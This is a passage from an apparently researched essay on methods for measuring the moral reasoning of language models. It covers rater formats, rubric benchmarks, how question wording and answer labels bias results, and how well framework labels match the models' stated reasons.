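The last column may matter more to users. The leading models agreed with each other about grounds more than people did, so someone who consulted several models might hear a narrower range of reasons than someone who asked several people. In the deontology items, annotators chose promise-keeping more often than any other principle, at 26.9 per cent. The models chose it much less often and relied more on harm, respect and justice. They might tell Dana that her silence would harm the firm, whereas a person would say that she had broken a commitment to it.

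None of this shows that a rater can identify the grounds for a judgement from free text, because annotators and models picked the grounds from a list. Machidon and colleagues collected short written reasons for the utilitarianism and virtue items but left them out of the analysis.

### Four formats for a rater score

Suppose a model gives Dana this advice:

> I would talk to Tom first and give him a week to withdraw the claim. If he refuses, I would report him. The firm trusts you to be honest, and you would fail it by staying silent. But he could lose his job over £200 if you report him today, and a warning will probably get the money back.

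Another model writes only, "Report him. You owe the firm honesty, and false claims cost it money." A rater might score the two answers as follows.

| Format | Longer answer | Shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| One category | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
| 7-point scale for each framework | Utilitarian 5, deontological 5 | Utilitarian 2, deontological 2 |
| 100 points divided among frameworks | Utilitarian 50, deontological 50 | Utilitarian 50, deontological 50 |
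| Four separate criteria | Meets three | Meets one |

A rater can assign each answer to a single category, the ethical framework that dominates it. *Conscience conflict?* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) used seven categories: utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics, justice, pragmatism and moral conflict. Five open models answered six dilemmas ten times each, and one rater categorised all 300 justifications. In one dilemma, a maid of honour learns through her job that her best friend's fiancé is embezzling money. The rater assigned one justification to virtue ethics because it stressed loyalty and honesty, and another to care ethics because it stressed that a marriage built on lies would harm the friend. Both justifications appeal to honesty towards a friend, so a second rater could easily have chosen differently.

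This format makes answers easy to count and can include any number of frameworks, but it cannot record that an answer mixes them. Dana's longer answer gives weight to both theories, and one more sentence about honesty might change its category.

A rater can use a separate 7-point scale for each framework, scoring how strongly the answer relies on utilitarian reasons and on deontological reasons, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very strongly). The separate scales distinguish the two answers to Dana, although each answer is balanced. But one rater may give a 4 where another gives a 6, and the difference between 2 and 3 may not equal the difference between 5 and 6. Two scores of 5 also do not show which framework would prevail if they conflicted. In the longer answer, for example, the duty to report prevails if the warning fails.

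The rater divides 100 points among the frameworks according to each one's share of the argument. This records balance but not strength, so both answers receive 50 and 50. The format suits a study of steering because it uses the same scale as the weights a user sets. An extra category for other reasons would let the rater give some points to friendship.

The fixed total affects the statistics. With two frameworks, every point added to one comes off the other, so their scores have a correlation of exactly −1. With *k* categories whose scores vary equally, the average correlation between them is

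$$\bar{r} = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

which is −0.5 for three categories. A negative correlation between utilitarian and deontological points may therefore reflect only the scoring format.

With *separate criteria*, the rater answers several yes-or-no questions. For Dana, the questions might be whether the answer names a duty she owes, predicts how reporting would affect someone, compares the effects of two options, and treats a duty as binding whatever the consequences. The longer answer meets the first three criteria, and the shorter one meets only the first. If two raters disagree, the researcher can see which questions they answered differently.

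The rubric in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) gives credit for applying a framework, but not for naming it, following rules in general or agreeing with its verdict. The answer "From a utilitarian perspective, report him, because company policy requires it" would count fully towards the utilitarian label rate but earn no credit for utilitarian reasoning under this rubric. Its appeal to company policy would not earn credit as Kantian deontology either.

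Criteria are limited because someone has to choose them in advance. If nobody thought to ask about Dana's own position at the firm, an answer that discussed it well would get no credit for it. The total score also depends on how many criteria the author wrote for each framework and how much weight each one has.

### Political slant as a model case

The clearest example of a language model rating free text comes from a study of politics, *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025). Kim, Evans and Schein steered three open models towards liberal or conservative positions by changing their internal activity. The models wrote essays on nine issues, including abortion, immigration and gun control, each beginning "Regarding [the issue], I believe that". The study used six settings for how many attention heads to change and seven for the strength of the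 change, which produced 3 × 9 × 6 × 7 = 1,134 essays.

GPT-4o then read each essay and rated the writer's political ideology from 1, "strongly conservative", to 7, "strongly liberal", with 4 for neither. It had to reply with only a number. (The results treat high scores as conservative, so Kim and colleagues presumably reversed the scale afterwards.) As with the label probability, an essay that argued both sides strongly could get the same score on this single scale as one with no political content.

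To check GPT-4o's ratings, Kim and colleagues recruited three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans in the United States. Yuan and colleagues object that these people annotated only 21 samples, and Kim and colleagues' appendix confirms the number. The 21 essays were chosen at random, made up less than 2 per cent of the total, and all came from Llama-2-7b-chat. GPT-4o's ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.91 with the people's average ratings. This statistic measures how closely the scores match, so it would fall if GPT-4o consistently rated essays as more liberal than people did. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the essays, was 0.952.

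The small sample leaves some uncertainty, but not enough to explain the result. If 0.91 were an ordinary correlation, its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.79 to 0.96. The choice of essays is a bigger problem. People rated only the essays by Llama-2, which responded more strongly to steering than the other two models, and a wide spread of opinions makes a high correlation easier to get. GPT-4o might agree less closely with people on the essays by Mistral and Vicuna. Kim and colleagues recommend that later studies keep checking model ratings against human ones.

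The same procedure could fail for ethical theories. American readers know what liberals and conservatives tend to say about abortion, but an argument about Dana gives fewer clues to the theory behind it, and many of its sentences could support either theory. GPT-4o's success with political slant is therefore a reason to test language models as raters of ethical reasoning, but it doesn't show that they would rate it accurately.

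Reading the text also revealed a problem that a label probability would not have shown. When Kim and colleagues steered the model more strongly than in their final setup, its essays became incoherent or incomplete.

### Which framework and how well

A thoroughly utilitarian answer can still be badly reasoned, so the quality of the reasoning needs a separate score. A quality rubric may favour answers that draw on several ethical theories, because such rubrics usually reward a model for noticing every important consideration. If a researcher steers a model towards utilitarianism, its quality score could then fall simply because the model says less about duties.

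*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee, Calcott and colleagues, 2025) scores the quality of models' reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. In about 59 per cent of them a person wants advice, as Dana might, and in the rest an AI system must itself decide what to do. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma, and a second expert reviewed each rubric. The criteria cover whether the reasoning identifies the relevant considerations, connects them logically, proceeds clearly, helps the person decide, and avoids harmful advice.

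Each criterion has a weight from +3 for a critically important point to −3 for a critically damaging one. An answer scores 100 if it meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones, and 0 if it does the reverse. Written out from that description, the score is the share of the total weight that an answer earns:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{weight of positive criteria met} + \text{weight of negative criteria avoided}}{\text{total weight}}$$

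This calculation drops the minus signs. Suppose Dana's rubric gives +3 for identifying her duty of honesty, +2 for suggesting a talk with Tom, +1 for considering their friendship, and −3 for advising her to help him hide the claim. The longer answer earns 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 of the 9 available points, or 89%.

The Chiu team tested whether the rubrics favoured one verdict. Experts wrote careful arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas, and the two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference that was not statistically significant. When experts deliberately wrote reasoning of low, medium and high quality, the scores did differ significantly. Both results suggest that the rubrics measure something other than the verdict. Skilled writers also scored well below the maximum in the first test.

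A language model, GPT-oss-120b, was used to check which criteria each answer met. Its results agreed with expert judgements almost as well as those of the best model tested, at about one eightieth of the cost. Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, so a second version of the score divides the average score by the average length in thousands of characters. A model that averaged 2,000 characters would lose half its score, even if the extra length was useful detail rather than padding.

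The main results concern the reasoning that models write before their final answer. For closed models, the scored text is usually the provider's summary of that reasoning. The scores therefore measure the advice a user reads less directly than their name suggests, although *MoReBench* also scores final answers separately.

In a further set of 150 dilemmas, models must reason under one of five theories, including Kantian deontology and Jeremy Bentham's act utilitarianism. Experts wrote the scoring criteria from within each theory, so a utilitarian answer does not lose points for neglecting duties. The study reports that models are partial to those two theories. If that means they score higher when told to use them, it is evidence of skill, but it would not show which theory a model prefers when Dana asks for help without naming one.

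### Are the models or the rubrics at fault?

*MoReBench* concluded that the moral reasoning of leading models was lacking. Zhu and Lazar argue that its rubrics were partly responsible for this finding. They first asked models to write rubrics for dilemmas, as the human experts had done. GPT-oss-120b then checked how many points from each human rubric appeared in the model's version. Across 100 dilemmas, rubrics by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro captured between 83.6 and 89.0 per cent of the human content, weighted by importance. The same models' ordinary answers scored between 68.2 and 71.9 against the human rubrics. On this evidence, the models could identify many considerations that they left out of their answers.

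The test may be too easy to show much more than that. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, captured 85.7 per cent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Mistral's ordinary answers scored only 54.1. Listing many considerations is easier than deciding how they bear on Dana's choice. Zhu and Lazar accept that the two tasks differ, and say that the rubric method cannot establish whether a recommendation follows coherently from the reasoning before it.

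They then looked at the wording of the human criteria. Under the instructions for the original rubrics, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. But one criterion required an answer to describe the bad precedent set by habitually ignoring a therapist's advice, which a good answer could easily omit. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas and proposed more general wording for those that were too specific, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The two models together rewrote 44 per cent of the criteria.

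The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 even though their answers had not changed, and each model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points. This is strong evidence that an absolute score depends heavily on the wording of the rubric, and that a score of 70 does not by itself show poor moral reasoning.

It is weaker evidence that the models reason well. More general criteria are easier to meet, and the rewrite reduced the gap between the best and worst models from 11.7 to 7.6 points. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, finished with 89.0, less than a point behind GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also helped rewrite the test they were scored on. In a separate check, three language models judged that, on average, human criteria met the generality rule 59.6 per cent of the time, against 80.8 per cent for criteria written by models. That supports the complaint about wording, but language models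 may prefer criteria written in their own style.

The rewrite changed the models' scores more than their ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first, second and third both before and after it, and the last three models also kept their places. The order changed only in the middle, where the differences between models were small. A researcher could therefore use such a rubric to find large differences between models, but would need to score human answers to the same dilemmas in the same way before calling a score of either 70 or 89 good.

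## The case for asking the same question in several forms

Rewording the *MoReBench* rubrics raised models' scores by about 18 points on average, although no answer had changed. A label probability can also move when only the prompt changes. Researchers who take a third position argue that every score is a mixture:

$$\text{score} = \text{judgement} + \text{method effect} + \text{random error}$$

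The method effect is the part of a result that comes from how the question is asked or the answer is scored. Asking Dana's question a hundred times in the same words reduces the random error but leaves the method effect in every answer. Huang asked models for moral ratings and found that 40 per cent of repeated questions got exactly the same rating each time, even though the models sampled their answers. For a typical model, chance accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation between equivalent questions, and the form of the question accounted for the rest.

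Asking the same question in several forms tests whether a model's answer depends on details that should not matter. Suppose a model favours reporting Tom in a yes/no question, on a numerical scale and in its own words. A preference for the word "yes" could explain the yes/no answer, but not the number or the written response. The more the forms differ in their possible faults, the less likely it is that their agreement is a coincidence. On this view, no single form is trustworthy by itself, and agreement between forms is the best available evidence when there is no answer key.

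### Option labels in the Moral Machine

In the Moral Machine, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the respondent chooses who survives. Takemoto gave language models many such scenarios, calling the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2", and inferred preferences such as saving people over pets. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated the test on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with 50,000 scenarios and got virtually identical results, so the original finding was sound by the standard of test–retest reliability.

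Renaming the options "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed the model's choices, and swapping which outcome was called "Case 1" also made a notable difference.

The scenarios were also flawed because some characteristics appeared more often under one label than the other. If Case 1 spares the younger group in 60 per cent of the scenarios, a model that always answers "Case 1" will spare the young 60 per cent of the time and appear to prefer them. When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, some models no longer showed a significant preference on several characteristics.

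The same models stayed accurate across prompts when the scenarios involved no real dilemma. This suggests that the form of a question matters most when a model does not strongly favour one answer. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and most of the evidence about current models comes from Huang.

### Twenty-four ways to ask for a rating

Huang used 20 established dilemmas on subjects such as sacrificing some people to save others, redistributing money and assisted dying. Each dilemma offers two courses of action. The *cost–benefit course* breaks a moral rule or sacrifices someone for the greater good, and the alternative keeps to the rule. Huang made 1.35 million separate requests to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations that differed in how much reasoning was requested. The main results cover 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the other two, which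 were about a vet.

One part of the study asked for numerical ratings, for example of how morally acceptable an action is from 0 to 10. The question varied in four ways:

- the scale ran from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100;
- the wording used "acceptable", "right" or "should";
- high numbers meant approval or disapproval;
- the question concerned the cost–benefit course or the alternative.

This makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 forms. Huang converted every rating to an acceptability between 0 and 1 and defined the model's stance on a dilemma as

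$$\theta = \bar{a}_{\text{cost–benefit}} - \bar{a}_{\text{alternative}}$$

where each *ā* is an average over the forms. In Dana's case, keeping quiet could be the cost–benefit course, since it breaks a rule of honesty to save Tom's job. If keeping quiet had an average acceptability of 0.40 and reporting him 0.70, the stance would be −0.30.

The stances were fairly stable across forms. Stances can range from −1 to +1, and in every configuration those on the 18 dilemmas spanned at least two thirds of that range. The inconsistency between forms, measured as a standard deviation after removing sampling noise, was between 0.10 and 0.21, with a median of 0.14. A stance of −0.30 in Dana's case would therefore be a moderately reliable sign that a model preferred reporting, but a stance of −0.05 would not.

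Changing the scale from 10 points to 100 made little difference. The choice between "acceptable", "right" and "should" accounted for 45 per cent of the variation between forms, the largest share. Some of this may come from differences in meaning, because people can think it acceptable for Dana to keep quiet without thinking that she should.

### Approve or oppose

Huang also asked yes/no questions in pairs, such as "Do you approve of keeping quiet?" and "Do you oppose keeping quiet?", to separate the model's judgement from any tendency to favour the word "yes" or "no". A consistent model that answers "yes" to one should answer "no" to the other.

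Let *p*<sub>+</sub> be the probability that the model endorses the cost–benefit course when "yes" endorses it, and *p*<sub>−</sub> the probability that it does so when "no" endorses it. The pair gives two numbers:

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

Here *z* estimates the model's stance and *b* estimates the pull of the word. Suppose a model says "yes" to approving of Dana's silence 30 per cent of the time, so *p*<sub>+</sub> = 0.30. It says "no" to opposing her silence 90 per cent of the time, so *p*<sub>−</sub> = 0.90. Then

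$$z = 0.30 + 0.90 - 1 = 0.20, \qquad b = 0.30 - 0.90 = -0.60$$

The model leans slightly towards silence and is strongly biased towards answering "no". A researcher who asked only whether it approved of silence would have concluded that it was against silence by 70 to 30, while one who asked only whether it opposed silence would have found it in favour by 90 to 10.

Both *z* and *b* are necessary, because *z* = 0 alone is not evidence of a balanced view. A model that answers "no" to everything has *p*<sub>+</sub> = 0 and *p*<sub>−</sub> = 1, so *z* = 0 and *b* = −1. A model that is undecided and favours neither word also has *z* = 0, but its *b* is 0.

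Huang asked each question twice, once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" first, to separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position. The average of the two values of *b* is the word effect, and half the difference between them is the position effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest word effect. Its *b* was −0.91 with "yes" first and about −0.48 with "no" first, which gives a word effect of −0.70 and a position effect of −0.21 that favoured the option printed last. The model said "yes" about 5 per cent of the time in the first order and 26 per cent in the second, while a consistent model would have said it half the time. These figures are less certain than most in the study because only 43 per cent of the planned sets of questions produced a full set of readable answers.

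### Attachment to the affirmative verdict

Some models passed this test and failed a different one. Huang replaced the words with letters, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no, then varied which letter meant yes and which came first. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had shown almost no preference for either word, with a word effect of −0.03. With letters, it favoured the affirmative verdict by +0.42, so it affirmed about 71 per cent of the time when a consistent model would have affirmed 50 per cent. In an ordinary yes/no question, a bias towards affirming could cancel a bias against the word "yes", making the model look unbiased. The preference for affirming also appeared with numerals, symbols and other labels, ranging from +0.16 to +0.42 depending on the labels and the amount of reasoning.

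But this result depended on the words "approve" and "oppose". When Huang asked complete questions about each of the two courses of action, Luna's preference for affirming fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, and the confidence intervals included zero. The word effect, which had been close to zero, became −0.29, towards "no". The +0.42 therefore does not measure a general trait of Luna. "Approve" and "oppose" are also imperfect opposites, since someone torn over Dana's silence might sincerely say yes to both or no to both.

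Averaging over forms removes only the effects of the features the researcher thought to vary, and a different set of equivalent questions may reveal others. This is a real difficulty for the third position. Its defenders can reply that a researcher who used only one form would have the same problem and no way to detect it.

Reasoning did not reliably help either. It moved Sonnet 4.5's *b* closer to zero, from −0.91 to −0.22. In Luna it halved the bias toward the affirmative verdict but left the ordinary yes/no result almost unchanged, so a researcher who used only that test would have missed the improvement. GPT-5.4-mini had no word effect without reasoning, but a word effect of +0.18 with a little reasoning.

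Method effects can also change after a model's release. One measure of Claude Sonnet 4.6's sensitivity to order roughly halved over seven weeks under the same model name, while its difference between "approve" and "oppose" stayed at −0.273. A fixed correction for order would therefore not have worked on both dates.

### Close cases

The pull of a word has little room to act when a model is already certain. Huang described this with a logistic curve:

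$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

Here *θ* is the stance from the ratings, *m* is the strength of the pull, and *s* controls how gradually the answers change as the stance moves from one side to the other. Suppose *m* and *s* are both 0.2. If the stance on Dana's case is neutral, with *θ* = 0, the two probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and *b* is 0.46. If the stance firmly favours silence, with *θ* = 0.8, the same pull gives probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95, and *b* is only 0.04.

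A test made of easy questions can therefore make any model look consistent. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was nearly undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still had a *b* close to zero, which is fairly good evidence that the words did not sway it. Gemini 3 Flash also had a *b* close to zero, but it was nearly undecided on only three dilemmas, so a bias had little chance to appear.

The curve predicts averages better than single cases. Huang fitted it to Claude Haiku 4.5 and predicted the model's behaviour on ten new dilemmas. The predicted word effect was −0.44 and the observed one was −0.49. For position, the figures were −0.37 and −0.32, although reusing the old average would have been closer. The predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for word effects and 0.39 for position effects. A researcher therefore cannot recover the model's view of Dana's dilemma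 by subtracting its average bias towards "no" from its answer, and needs to ask about that dilemma in several forms.

### Decisions in free text

Huang also removed the answer options. The model was given the story, the two courses of action and one of 12 prompts, and wrote what it would do in its own words. A second model then recorded which course the answer indicated, or that there was no clear choice. As with a rater score, a model reads free text, but here it records only the decision and does not assess the reasons for it.

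A Claude model and a GPT model transcribed 23,035 answers from 21 of the configurations. They agreed on 99.3 per cent of the answers that both scored. In all 159 disagreements, one model recorded a choice and the other recorded none. Swapping the order of the two courses of action in the transcriber's instructions did not reverse any decisions.

Huang checked 120 answers by hand, mostly hard ones. The human and model transcriptions almost always agreed on which option an answer chose. When agreement on whether the answer made a choice at all was included, the overall rate was 88 per cent for the Claude transcriber and 78 per cent for the GPT one. Advice to talk to Tom first and report him only if he refuses to pay would probably be one of the hard answers. A transcriber needs the option to record "no clear choice", or it will record decisions that the model did not make.

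The three ways of asking have different weaknesses but put the dilemmas in much the same order. For each configuration, Huang correlated the free-text decisions with the ratings across the 18 dilemmas. The median correlation was 0.87, with a range of 0.77 to 0.94. The decisions' median correlation with *z*, the stance from the paired yes/no questions, was also 0.87.

Agreement across question forms is most persuasive when a model gives an unusual answer. On a dilemma labelled "Rwanda", Gemini 3 Flash had a stance of +0.99 in favour of the cost–benefit course, while the average for leading models was −0.67. It rated that course acceptable whether high or low numbers meant "acceptable", and it chose the same course in free text. These results make a difference in judgement much more likely than a mistake about the format.

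### From decisions to probabilities and reasons

The correlation of 0.87 doesn't directly support label probabilities or rater scores, because Huang tested neither. A requested rating is a number that the model writes in answer to a question about acceptability, not the probability of a framework label. A model could rate Dana's silence at 4 out of 10 in every format and still name "deontology" for reasons unrelated to that rating.

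In the supplement's one direct comparison with token probabilities, Huang compared the probability of each answer option with how often the model gave that answer when sampled. The comparison used two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B. On a log-odds scale, where a slope of 1 means that the two measures match, the slope was 1.00 for Nemotron and 1.11 for Qwen. This is reassuring about the probability readings, but the two measures should match because sampling draws from the same probabilities. The comparison does not show that token probabilities agree with ratings or free text.

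Qwen also shows how exact readings can mislead. Its results had a median variation of zero within a form but a spread of 0.345 between equivalent forms, so the method effect remained even without sampling noise.

The same care would improve the label probability. Yuan and colleagues asked for the framework in one way. A researcher could reverse the order of "deontology" and "utilitarianism", replace the names with short definitions, or ask for the framework before the verdict. If four such prompts gave label probabilities of 0.82, 0.71, 0.55 and 0.40 for Dana's case, the average would be 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.18. That is a less impressive result than 0.62 alone, and a more useful one. (Asking before the verdict may change the question as well as its form, so a researcher should report that version separately.)

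Raters agreed almost perfectly on transcription, but they are unlikely to agree as closely when they score reasons. An answer such as "I would report him" leaves little to interpret. To decide whether the paragraph that follows is utilitarian, a rater has to interpret sentences that fit both theories, and agreement on transcription doesn't show that raters will agree on this.

The correlation of 0.87 between two methods used on one model is also only slightly higher than the correlation between two models tested with one method. The ratings from any two of the 23 configurations had a median squared correlation of 0.70, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84. Most of these pairs were different models, though some were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Much of the agreement between methods may come from differences between the dilemmas that nearly every model recognises,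 such as that one sacrifice is easier to justify than another. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the methods measure something about moral dilemmas, but weaker evidence that they measure what is particular to each model.

### A table of traits by methods

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a more demanding test, in which a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and compares all the correlations. The table of these correlations is known as the multitrait–multimethod matrix.

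The traits must be able to vary separately, so the two label probabilities are unsuitable because they always add up to one. Suitable traits would be how far an answer relies on consequences and how far it relies on duties, since Dana's adviser could discuss both at length or neither. With a *probability method*, researchers could ask the model two separate questions, whether its answer rests on consequences and whether it rests on a duty, and read the probability of "yes" for each. With a *rater method*, raters could score each trait on its own 7-point scale.

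Across several hundred answers, the correlations might look like this. The numbers are invented, and those in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Consequences, probability | Duties, probability | Consequences, rater | Duties, rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences, probability | (0.90) | | | |
| Duties, probability | 0.70 | (0.90) | | |
| Consequences, rater | 0.35 | 0.15 | (0.90) | |
| Duties, rater | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.70 | (0.90) |

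The scores depend more on the method than on the trait being measured. The two measures of consequences correlate at 0.35, as do the two measures of duties, which is modest convergent validity at best. Different traits correlate at 0.70 when the same method measures both, so a rater's score for duties predicts that rater's score for consequences better than the probability method does.

Suppose each score is the sum of independent parts for trait, method and error, the methods are unrelated, and all the scores have the same variance. The correlation of 0.35 between different methods measuring the same trait is then the trait's share of the variance. The correlation of 0.15, where both trait and method differ, comes from a real link between the traits. Subtracting it from 0.70, the correlation between different traits measured by the same method, leaves 0.55 as the method's share. The remaining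 0.10 is error.

A model biased towards answering "yes" would assign that answer a high probability on both questions. Similarly, a rater who favours long answers would give them high scores on both scales. Reliability would be excellent in both cases, so the bracketed figures would not reveal either bias.

A valid pair of methods would show the opposite pattern, with, say, a correlation of 0.70 for the same trait across methods and 0.20 for different traits within one method. Huang compared several methods but measured only one trait, the stance towards the cost–benefit course, so the study has no comparison between traits.

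### How much of a score belongs to the instrument

In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) directly estimated how much of the variation came from each source, though the study measured what models prefer for themselves, not moral judgement. Earlier studies of these preferences had reached conflicting conclusions, but they used different questions, models and outcomes, so nobody could tell which of these differences explained the conflict.

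Hung put the same 15 outcomes to eight models, including shutdown, loss of memory between conversations and human oversight. There were five instruments:

- a choice between two outcomes;
- a prediction by the model of its own choice;
- a game in which the model gives up points to avoid an outcome, with the intensity stated in numbers;
- the same kind of game with the intensity stated in words;
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth another.

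Each combination was run five times, for a total of 11,400 scored requests. The main analysis covers five of the eight models because the other three, Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 and Hermes, had too much missing data.

The instruments use different units, so Hung standardised each model's scores on each instrument. This removes overall differences between models and between instruments, and leaves how each model ranks the outcomes. The variance divided as follows.

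| Source | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| Outcomes that all models and instruments rank alike | 17.9 |
| Instruments that rank the outcomes differently for all models | 29.7 |
| Models that rank the outcomes differently on all instruments | 2.7 |
| Rankings specific to one model on one instrument | 18.6 |
| Differences between repeats | 31.1 |

The rows of 2.7 and 18.6 per cent describe the differences between models. Only the 2.7 per cent would remain if the instrument changed. The 18.6 per cent depends on the instrument and makes up 87.6 per cent of the two combined, calculated from the unrounded figures. Noise alone would produce some apparent dependence on the instrument, so Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which every instrument measured the same preferences. In these simulations, the instrument-dependent share averaged 27.8 per cent and never exceeded 44.2 per cent.

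Results correlated strongly when the instruments used nearly the same question. Choices and predictions of those choices correlated at 0.99, and the two games correlated at 0.86. But choices correlated at 0.01 with the game that used numbers and at −0.29 with the game that used words. Two similar prompts can therefore suggest convergent validity that disappears when a researcher adds a different kind of prompt.

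The 87.6 per cent figure probably overstates the method effect. Huang varied the wording of what was meant to be one question, while Hung's instruments test rather different things. A model might dislike shutdown more than repetitive work and still refuse to give up points to avoid either. Hung also had to write new wording for the favourable outcomes in the game that used words, and an error there could have produced the negative correlation. The study came from a short research sprint, and the main estimate rests on only five models. Still, the share stayed between 77.7 and 93.4 per cent when Hung removed any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that suited the games poorly.

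Some preferences were much more stable than others. *Generalisability* is the share of the variance in a set of average scores that would reappear with new instruments and new repeats. Generalisability was 0.89 for models' attitudes to human oversight, which is high enough to compare models, but zero for four outcomes, including deletion of a model's weights and loss of memory. An average over many questions can hide differences of this size, so a study of moral judgement should report agreement for each dilemma or each type of dilemma.

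The same figures show how a researcher should spend a fixed budget. For a model's ranking of all 15 outcomes, generalisability is

$$G = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{model, instrument}}/n_i + V_{\text{repeat}}/(n_i n_r)}$$

where each *V* is the variance from the matching row of the table, *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of instruments and *n<sub>r</sub>* is the number of repeats. With five instruments and five repeats, *G* was 0.35. Doubling the repeats would raise it to 0.38, and doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments. With 100 requests for each outcome, one instrument used 100 times would give a *G* of only 0.12, while 20 instruments used five times each would give 0.68.

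## Does the reasoning fit the label the model chose?

A label probability can measure moral reasoning only if the label describes the reasons that follow it. If models often name one framework but argue from the other, a researcher who reads only the labels will misdescribe the reasoning, even if the probabilities are exact.

### What the annotators checked

Yuan and colleagues recruited native English speakers from the United Kingdom and the United States through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. These annotators read complete sentences that named one of the two frameworks and gave a justification, and decided whether the justification matched the framework. They judged 100 random answers from each of two models, and accepted 81 per cent of LLaMA-2's and 85 per cent of Vicuna's. There is no figure for Yi-1.5, the model that broke the required format most often.

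With 100 sentences, the 95 per cent margin of error for LLaMA-2 is

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.81 \times 0.19}{100}} \approx 0.08$$

so the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 73 to 89 per cent. The four-point difference between the models could easily be due to chance.

The design creates a larger uncertainty, because the annotators saw the label before the reason, which may have affected how they read it. "This was wrong, because the firm relies on honest claims" suggests financial losses to someone who has just read "utilitarianism" and a duty to someone who has just read "deontology". Yuan and colleagues do not report including any sentences deliberately mismatched with their labels, so an annotator who agreed with everything would have produced a score of 100 per cent. They also do not report how many people judged each sentence or how often those people agreed.

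Mismatched sentences would have made the result much easier to interpret. Let *f* be the share of sentences whose reasons really fit the label, *h* the share of fitting sentences that annotators accept, and *a* the share of non-fitting sentences that they accept by mistake. The share they accept overall is

$$m = f h + (1 - f)\, a \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{m - a}{h - a}$$

Lenient annotators might accept 95 per cent of the fitting sentences and half of the others. An overall acceptance rate of 81 per cent would then mean that only 69 per cent of the labels fitted. Strict annotators might accept 85 per cent of the fitting sentences and 20 per cent of the others, in which case the same overall rate would mean that 94 per cent fitted. Asking the annotators to rate some sentences written to fit their labels and others written to clash with them would have given estimates of *h* and *a*.

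The check still provides some evidence. The annotators rejected 19 of LLaMA-2's sentences, so they were not approving everything, and most of the justifications seemed right to ordinary readers.

### What 81 per cent would do to the scale

Suppose that 81 per cent of the labels fit and that every mismatched sentence really argues from the other framework. If *U* is the average label probability, the share of answers with utilitarian reasons is

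$$U' = f U + (1 - f)(1 - U)$$

Full steering moved LLaMA-2's average label probability between 19.6 and 83.5 per cent, a range of 64 points. With *f* = 0.81, the share of answers with utilitarian reasons would run from 31 to 71 per cent, a range of 40 points. Sampling error in *f* alone means that the second range could be anything from about 30 to 50 points. Steering would still change the reasons a good deal, but a user who asked for no utilitarianism would get utilitarian reasons in about three answers out of ten.

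This calculation is an illustration, because its main assumption may be false. Some rejected sentences may fit neither theory, such as "From a deontological perspective, this was acceptable, because anyone would find it awkward to report a friend." If all the rejected sentences were like this and equally common under both labels, excluding them would restore the original range of 20 to 84 per cent. Annotators may also have rejected some sentences that did fit the label.

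Mismatches could also be more common under one label. Without steering, LLaMA-2 averaged 62.5 per cent for utilitarianism. If 19 answers in every 100 named utilitarianism but argued from duty, and no answer did the reverse, the share with utilitarian reasons would be about 43 per cent, and the model would lean towards deontology. If 19 in every 100 instead named deontology but gave utilitarian reasons, and no answer did the reverse, the share would be about 81 per cent. Yuan and colleagues give one acceptance rate for each model and do not break it down by label or steering setting, so the check cannot rule out either case.

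### First tokens and written answers

*My Answer is C* compared first-token probabilities with written answers in six models from the Llama-2 and Mistral families, using 414 of the Pew opinion questions with the options in ten orders. The first-token answer was the most probable option letter at the start of the response. The written answer was the option that a trained classifier identified in the response the model wrote. The two answers differed in 66.2 per cent of cases for the smallest Llama-2 model and 13.3 per cent for the largest.

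Refusals caused much of the disagreement, but far from all of it. When the prompt included a sample answer, "Answer: C", to show the format, the first token of the largest Llama-2 favoured C about 85 per cent of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the smallest Llama-2 refused every question in the moral scenarios section, but a researcher who looked only at option letters would still have recorded an answer to each one.

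Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *Look at the Text* by testing which method was more robust. The table shows their results on MMLU.

| Model | Mismatch (%) | Correct by first token (%) | Correct by written answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4 | 34.9 | 43.1 |
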